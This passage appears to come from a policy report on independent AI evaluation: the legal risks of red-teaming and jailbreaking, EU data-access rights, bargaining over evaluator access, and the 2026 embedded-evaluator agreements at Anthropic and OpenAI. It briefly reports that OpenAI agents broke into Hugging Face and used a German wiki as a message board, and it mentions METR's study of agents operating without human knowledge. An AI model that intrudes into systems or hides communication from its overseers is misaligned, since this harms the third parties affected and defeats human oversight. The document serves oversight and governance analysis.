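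In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, although the sites' terms banned false information. A federal judge in Washington, D.C. held that breaking such terms wouldn't by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The ruling supports similar research on AI products, but other courts don't have to follow it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information, even though his purpose was forbidden. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

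By the same reasoning, an evaluator who sends a forbidden prompt from a valid account probably hasn't accessed anything without authorization. A prompt that exposes another customer's files is much riskier, because the evaluator had no right to those files. The Court left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

It is also riskier for an evaluator to return to a service after being banned. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop and tried to block it. An evaluator whose account has been suspended should get legal advice before opening another one. Using somebody else's API key without permission can carry a similar legal risk.

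An evaluator who defeats a hacking claim under the CFAA can still be liable for breach of contract. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity in its dispute with Amazon over an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for users. On the evidence so far, the court held, the users were accessing Amazon's computers and Perplexity wasn't (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). That holding could help an evaluator who gives volunteers a tool for testing chatbots from their own accounts. But it could also shift the legal risk onto the volunteers, and the court said that Amazon could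 still set private terms for its users. The law firm ZwillGen says the result may depend on how much control the tool's maker has over each interaction.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defines this as testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. It also may not cover a test for political bias, though an ordinary test of that kind shouldn't need unauthorised access.

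EU countries have their own computer-crime laws, based on a 2013 directive. The directive's introductory text states that breaking a website's terms shouldn't be the only basis for a criminal case. As in the United States, getting past a real security barrier carries much more legal risk than asking a model a question that the terms prohibit.

### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which may include AI software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

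In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias, harmful outputs and other problems in AI systems. The Librarian of Congress refused. The Copyright Office had concluded that obstacles such as account bans came mainly from companies' control of their platforms, and that an exemption wouldn't remove them.

The refusal of the 2024 petition for an exemption didn't make ordinary red teaming illegal. An evaluator doesn't need an exemption if the prompts don't bypass a technical lock on a copyrighted work. An existing exemption covers some good-faith security research, but it may not cover research on bias or false answers. The 2024 petition doesn't protect an evaluator who plans to defeat encryption or a login system, and the next regular decision on exemptions is due in October 2027.

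### Collecting data from large platforms in Europe

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on their services. Researchers don't have this right in the United States. Researchers at nonprofits can qualify, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study systemic risks in the EU. Under a separate procedure, national regulators can approve academic researchers' requests for non-public data.

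These duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues considered it unclear whether the Act covered language models. The answer depends on where people use the model:

- Grok's public replies appear on X, a designated platform, so Article 40(12) should cover them.
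- AI answers inside a designated search engine, such as Google Search, probably fall within that service too.
- A separate chatbot needs its own designation, or one for its search feature. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but a large number of users doesn't create the duty until the Commission acts.
- A developer's API is not a platform or a search engine just because it serves the same model.

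Even when the Act applies, the public-data rule doesn't give researchers access to private conversations, and they may struggle to use it at all. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asked X for data in June 2025 to help detect posts promoting apps that make fake nude images. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, reports that X refused, saying the application hadn't shown a link to the systemic risks the Act covers. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later emailed staff, but got no answer.

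Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, so this is one side of the dispute. But another project found the same refusal text in X's replies to many other applicants, which suggests that X wasn't responding to the details of each request. Apple and Google gave AlgorithmWatch fairly easy access to data from their app stores. Meta offered access too, but with conditions that made it harder to report harmful content.

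At the end of 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data. It also objected to X's ban on scraping by eligible researchers. A researcher who qualifies under Article 40(12) therefore has a much stronger legal argument against a scraping ban in Europe than CCDH had in California, though enforcing the right can take longer than the research project.

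### Donated chats and dangerous images

In the EU, an evaluator who collects chat logs usually has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Removing names may not be enough to avoid this, because a conversation can identify somebody through a job, an illness or a family dispute. The evaluator needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on privacy. Health information and details of someone's sex life need an additional justification. A user's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the conversation, so the evaluator may need to remove those passages or find another legal basis.

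The GDPR also lets users ask a developer for a copy of their personal data, which will often include saved chats, and users can then donate that copy to an evaluator. The developer can remove information if disclosing it would harm other people's rights, but it can't refuse the request simply because the user plans to give the file to a critic.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. Some state privacy laws exempt nonprofits, and medical privacy law usually doesn't cover a patient who gives their own chatbot conversation to a researcher. State privacy law, promises to donors, and an employer's confidentiality rules may still limit what the evaluator can do.

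Good intentions and a research plan may not be a defence to creating or keeping sexual images of children, so evaluators shouldn't try to produce them to test a filter. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can produce such images, so outsiders can't assume that existing law permits these tests. In their study of AI flaw reporting, Longpre and colleagues found guidance on such material in only one of 12 existing systems, the AI Incident Database.

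### Publishing a finding

Evaluators can usually publish their own test results if they haven't promised to keep them secret. Trade-secret law is a greater concern for leaked documents than for answers that any customer could obtain. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments, but it doesn't authorise a test that the contract forbids.

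A developer can sue an evaluator for defamation over a false accusation. In the United States, a company generally has to prove that a damaging factual statement was false. If a court treats the company as a public figure, the company must also prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Courts often, but not always, treat large companies as public figures in disputes about their products.

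Many European countries put more of the burden of proving a statement true on the publisher than the US does. A US evaluator may have to defend a case there because people can read the report online. A US appeals court lifted an order blocking X's Irish defamation suit against the watchdog Media Matters, finding that Media Matters had waited too long before trying to bring the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). US courts often won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment made under laws that lack protections similar to their own, but the evaluator may still have to pay for a defence.

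A 2024 EU directive requires member states to let courts dismiss, at an early stage, clearly unfounded lawsuits that target people for public participation, at least in cross-border cases. The directive doesn't protect careless false claims, so an evaluator who has found only a statistical difference between two endpoints should report that difference and not accuse the company of secretly replacing the model.

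### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent evaluation, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In the accompanying paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

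Longpre and colleagues would limit the legal promise to people who followed the agreed rules, so a company could still sue someone who misused the results. The company's promise wouldn't prevent a criminal prosecution either. These limits matter because criminals could claim to be researchers. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon, for example, might say they were testing the filter.

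Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because an automated filter acts before a court could decide whether a user acted in good faith. The paper suggests that trusted universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval would make it harder for criminals to qualify for protection, but it could exclude capable researchers without an institutional affiliation. A data breach could also still expose an approved researcher's dangerous outputs. The proposal answers much of the objection, but developers would still need some limits on the most dangerous tests.

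Developers have adopted parts of the paper's proposal. By the time it came out, OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety. In early 2026, the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its clients can choose to offer.

The most substantial commitment is in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did, promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for their tests or published findings. In return, the evaluators must avoid serious public-safety risks, handle user data lawfully and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay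 publication by more than 30 business days. But the developer chooses the evaluators using its published criteria, so someone who tests without being selected can't count on this protection.

US legislation has moved less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators. California's SB 53, passed later that year, protects certain employees who report dangers but does not give outside evaluators a right to test. In 2026, Davidson and colleagues were still asking for a standard "Research Use" addition to developers' terms, which would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

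The table gives typical risks for an evaluator with no special permission. National and state laws can change the result.

| Action | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask ordinary questions through a paid API and save the answers | Low risk | Low risk, if the answers contain no personal data |
| Try to jailbreak a model from a valid account | Account loss is a real risk; probable contract breach; hacking claim usually weak | Much the same, unless the developer has selected the evaluator under the EU code |
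| Use a script to collect answers from a consumer app | Contract breach under OpenAI's terms; hacking claim uncertain | Contract breach under OpenAI's terms; data-protection duties if personal data is involved |
| Open a new account after a ban | Contract breach and a serious risk of a hacking claim | Contract breach; possible crime if it involves defeating a security measure |
| Scrape public posts from a large platform | Hacking claim often weak; contract damages unsettled while X's appeal is pending | Qualifying researchers have a right to public data from designated platforms; the GDPR still applies |
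| Collect donated chat logs | Depends on state law, promises to donors and confidentiality duties | The GDPR applies, with stricter rules for health and other sensitive data |
| Bypass encryption or a login system | High risk under hacking and copyright law, unless authorised or covered by an exemption | High risk under national hacking and copyright laws |
| Publish an accurate, carefully worded criticism | Low risk of losing a defamation case, though defending one may be expensive | Usually defensible, but the evaluator may have to prove the claim true |
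| Generate or keep sexual images of children | Severe criminal risk | Severe criminal risk |

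## Does outside information give evaluators more bargaining power?

If a developer knows that an evaluator can publish something without its help, it has a reason to offer better terms, such as deeper access or fewer redactions. How much better the terms are should depend on what each side can still do or get without an agreement (its outside option).

### How outside options change the deal

The mathematician John Nash published the standard model of bargaining in 1950. Suppose an agreement between an evaluator and a developer is worth 10 units in total, counting whatever the two sides want, such as access, credibility or secrecy. Without an agreement, the evaluator has nothing to publish and gets 0. The developer can still sell its model without an outside assessment, which is worth 4. Together, they therefore gain 6 units by agreeing.

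Nash's solution is the split that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If the sides can trade units one for one, they share the gain equally, since 3 × 3 is more than 2 × 4 or 1 × 5. The evaluator gets 0 + 3 = 3 and the developer gets 4 + 3 = 7. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the two sides leave nothing unclaimed, sides in identical positions get identical shares, the units of measurement don't affect the result, and removing a split that nobody would have chosen doesn't affect it either.

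Suppose the evaluator has good outside evidence and can publish it without an agreement. Its outside option rises to 3. The developer's falls to 2, because refusing to cooperate no longer keeps the matter quiet. The gain from agreeing is now 5, split equally, so the evaluator gets 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 and the developer gets 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. Of the evaluator's extra 2.5 units, 1.5 come from the rise in its own outside option and 1 comes from the fall in the developer's.

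This result assumes that the evidence is credible, that the evaluator would publish it, and that the developer can't close the channel. The table shows what happens when these assumptions weaken.

| Situation | Evaluator's outside option | Developer's outside option | Evaluator gets | Developer gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outside evidence, or the developer can close the channel | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
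| Credible evidence that the evaluator would certainly publish | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Both sides see a 50% chance that the evaluator would publish | 1.5 | 3 | 4.25 | 5.75 |
| Publishing would cost the evaluator 2 units of future access | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the evaluator would lose more than 3 units of future access by publishing, it would be better off not publishing. The developer could then ignore the threat, and the split would return to 3 and 7.

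Outside evidence should help most if the evaluator can publish it while the talks continue. If the evaluator has to walk out of the talks to use its evidence, publishing is worth 3 to the evaluator, which is no more than it would have got from the original deal. The developer then has little reason to improve its offer. In a laboratory experiment published in 1989, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found that people bargained roughly this way, largely ignoring an outside option that was worse than the deal they could expect anyway.

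### What METR and Redwood could afford to lose

METR has been unusually open about how much it needs developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the published report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its main assessment.

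METR said that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. A similar concern influenced how Wijk and colleagues drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack and handled its redactions. METR stood by its conclusions in both reports.

In the model, an evaluator in METR's position loses a lot by publishing against a developer's wishes. The main loss is access, since METR takes no payment from developers for this work and raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, METR does publish unfavourable findings. In May, it criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that October.

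Redwood Research seems to have less to lose. Under a post by Buck Shlegeris, a reader compared AI evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron to keep a large client. The reply on Redwood's behalf was that it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be disappointing but "by no means an existential threat". This should make any threat it made to publish more believable. The Hugging Face investigation didn't test this, because Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt took part as a contractor to METR, under the same terms as METR's staff.

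That investigation is the best evidence from 2026 for the bargaining model. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July. The next day, METR published an outline of what outside investigators would need to examine after such incidents, and on 29 July the investigators began their first visit to OpenAI. By then OpenAI couldn't keep the attack quiet by refusing an outside investigation, and accepting one offered it some credibility. But OpenAI and the investigators must have been talking before METR's outline appeared, and the press and other companies were also putting pressure on OpenAI.

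The investigators don't seem to have gained much freedom to publish from the outside evidence, since OpenAI kept its broad right to redact. They gained more by pointing out gaps in their data, which led OpenAI to supply more transcripts. An evaluator that can tell readers what is missing has some leverage even without outside evidence.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

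In private, both companies wanted strict limits on publication until at least 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks whom Stan (2026) cites in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Summaries of the Reuters article disagree about what existing contracts allowed. Stan writes that one contract let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says that contracts prohibited this. Radar Digital's account is much more likely, because it matches the terms METR has described.

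On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started work at the company. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but couldn't veto their reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says the team has six members, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace.

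This was a change from Anthropic's earlier terms. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which its staff had begun under an older agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing.

The end of the veto didn't mean that readers saw more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow redactions in the October announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that the redactions mattered, and list important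 evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The older review used only Anthropic's own risk report, so it contained much less new confidential information to remove. Deeper access can therefore lead to a better-informed conclusion that readers find harder to check.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the details of several agreements. METR will start with misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

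Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This rule may prevent disputes like the one behind OpenAI's October dismissals, but it also limits how far Apollo can use what employees say to check the company's official account.

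| | Older METR review at Anthropic | Embedded METR staff at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Employee-like access | Selected models, data, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
| Can the developer veto the report? | Yes | No | No general veto announced |
| Can it require or request redactions? | Yes, of any part | Yes, of non-public information | Yes, of confidential information |
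| What can the evaluator disclose about them? | A summary of redactions | Whether they mattered to the findings | How they affect the conclusions |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements broke a promise. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The company didn't mention Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that it was backing away. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

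His criticism of the access seems right. An evaluator that can examine one training run may miss a problem in another, and access like an employee's would let it follow the problem further. The difference in publication rights is smaller. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is much like METR's at Anthropic, and neither right guarantees that readers will see the underlying evidence.

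In September, before the terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR were public, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR couldn't check the company because it had too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Giving up the veto doesn't answer this objection, because Anthropic could still decline to renew METR's access.

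### What best explains the terms

Outside evidence doesn't explain well why OpenAI offered evaluators narrower access than Anthropic did. The most damaging evidence of this kind in 2026 concerned OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face and used a German wiki as a message board. If such evidence led directly to better terms, OpenAI should have offered broader access than Anthropic. OpenAI may have had more to hide and therefore expected more harm from granting access, but a theory that allows for this would fit generous and restrictive terms equally well.

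Public pressure fits the timing better. Anthropic's older agreement with METR included a veto, and the new one came after Amodei publicly promised that evaluators could publish without editorial control. Breaking that promise would have been embarrassing. Reuters published its article on 13 October, after Anthropic's talks had reportedly moved on, so the article can't have caused that change, although questions from its reporters might have contributed. OpenAI also faced internal pressure. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the company was rethinking several safety strategies in response to fears from employees and others.

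Competition probably explains why OpenAI followed Anthropic's promise so quickly, but it didn't lead OpenAI to match Anthropic's access. Competition also reduces openness. For example, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to keep it from rivals. Reuters reports that both companies feared embedded staff might take secrets to other developers.

The prospect of regulation may have contributed. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that expects such a law gives up less by inviting evaluators early and may hope to influence the rules. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted in September that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should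 see or how they should report.

An evaluator's reputation also matters. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, while it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones as they learn how its models work. METR's track record probably explains the difference. Public pressure and outside evidence about Anthropic can't explain it, because all of these evaluators deal with the same developer at about the same time.

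The negotiations were private, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most likely explanation is that public pressure produced the promises and held Anthropic to much of what it had said, while competition led OpenAI to join. Outside evidence probably helped mainly by adding to that pressure. There is little sign that an evaluator got better terms by threatening to publish its own evidence.

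### Should readers assume the worst about what a developer withholds?

Secrecy can hurt a developer even without outside evidence. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers may be able to treat a seller's silence as bad news if the seller can prove how good its product is or say nothing, but can't lie.

Suppose five developers have safety scores from 1 to 5, and each knows its own score. If all of them stay silent, readers will assume each has the average score, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 do better by disclosing. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer with 3 discloses as well. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the developer with 2 also discloses. Only the worst developer stays silent, and readers can correctly assume that silence means a score of 1.

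The argument fails if disclosure harms the developer enough. Suppose proving a score reveals trade secrets, which is as bad for the developer as losing 1.2 points. The developers that scored 4 and 5 still disclose. The one that scored 3 would be left with 1.8, less than the 2 readers assume for a silent developer, so it stays silent. Readers who assumed that every silent developer scored 1 would badly underestimate it.

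Silence also reveals less if the developer may not have run the test, or if readers don't know there was anything to disclose. Even when they do know, readers may not infer that silence suggests bad news. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people weren't suspicious enough when others withheld information, so those with bad news often gained by staying silent.

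The 2026 agreements show how much disclosure terms matter. Companies could withdraw from METR's Frontier Risk Report without readers knowing, so readers couldn't count a withdrawal against them. By contrast, in October METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence. Readers then had a reason to ask why, but not to assume that the evidence was damaging, since publishing it could have helped competitors. METR also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

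Readers can learn more from a developer's silence when there are independent sources of information. If the victim of an intrusion has published logs of it, the developer can no longer plausibly say that there was nothing to report. An evaluator can then ask for a specific document, and if the developer refuses, readers can judge that refusal more easily than a general lack of openness.

### Rating a developer that discloses little

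Anyone who publishes safety ratings has to decide how to score secretive developers. Giving them low scores rewards openness, while making a best guess lets developers with bad news benefit from keeping quiet. Shlegeris points out that a company can more easily discredit a low score based on secrecy, especially among its own staff, who may know that its practices are better than the score suggests. AI Lab Watch had this problem with its low security score for Google.

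In the example of the five developers, a penalty for silence is worthwhile only if it changes behaviour. If the rater used a best guess, the three silent developers would each get a 2. Their true scores are 1, 2 and 3, so the ratings would be wrong by 2 points in total. If the rater instead gave every silent developer a 1 and nobody changed their behaviour, the total error would rise to 3 points.

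But the penalty might persuade the developer with 3 to disclose, because being left with 1.8 is better than getting a 1. Only the developers with 1 and 2 would then stay silent, and the total error would fall to 1 point. Marking down secretive developers can therefore make ratings more accurate, but only if the developers care enough about their scores to respond. Google may have cared too little about its score from AI Lab Watch, or it may have thought that publishing its security details would help attackers.

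One solution is to publish one score for the evaluator's best estimate of a developer's safety, with a range of uncertainty, and another for the developer's openness. AI Lab Watch could then have given Google a poor openness score without implying that Google's security was bad. But readers may look only at the safety estimate, which would weaken developers' incentive to disclose information.

Ratings that make companies easy to compare create a similar problem. Shlegeris thinks they are good for pressuring developers, but they can make developers less willing to share private information with the evaluator. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR chose to make companies hard to compare, giving up some pressure in return for cooperation from four competing companies.

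### How outside scrutiny could backfire

A developer that expects outsiders to use every disclosure against it may disclose less. It could publish fewer technical details, keep logs for less time, or let fewer employees speak to evaluators. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion in October included having company staff observe embedded teams and preventing evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The companies were concerned about leaks to rivals, but an observer could also discourage employees from raising a safety problem.

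A developer might also stop inviting evaluators. The bargaining model can represent this as a fall in the total value of an agreement. If the evaluator can get 3 without a deal and the developer can get 2, they have nothing to gain from an agreement worth less than 5, so the talks fail. The evaluator still gets 3 from publishing its outside evidence, as much as it would have got from the original deal, but it can no longer answer questions that only the developer's internal records could settle.

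The cases published so far don't show developers restricting evaluators' access in response to criticism. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR after the embarrassing August report, and Anthropic gave METR more access after an unfavourable review. But these cases are only weakly reassuring, because METR has said that it adjusted some decisions to protect its relationships, and developers may have reacted worse to a less careful evaluator. A developer that quietly decides never to invite outsiders may also leave no public record of that decision.

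Developers could also use outside scrutiny as an excuse to refuse evaluators internal access, arguing that customers already test the product, victims can report incidents and researchers can study public data. This would be a bad argument for many of the most important claims. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information seldom shows the exact conditions of a developer's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable results.

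A developer may refuse to share records on the grounds that the public already has the answer. Evaluators can make this excuse harder to use by ending each report based on outside evidence with the questions they couldn't answer and the records that would answer them. For example, an evaluator reporting on Hugging Face's logs could have asked OpenAI for its earlier security alerts and the dates on which staff reviewed them. OpenAI might still have refused, but it would have had difficulty arguing that the public already had this information.
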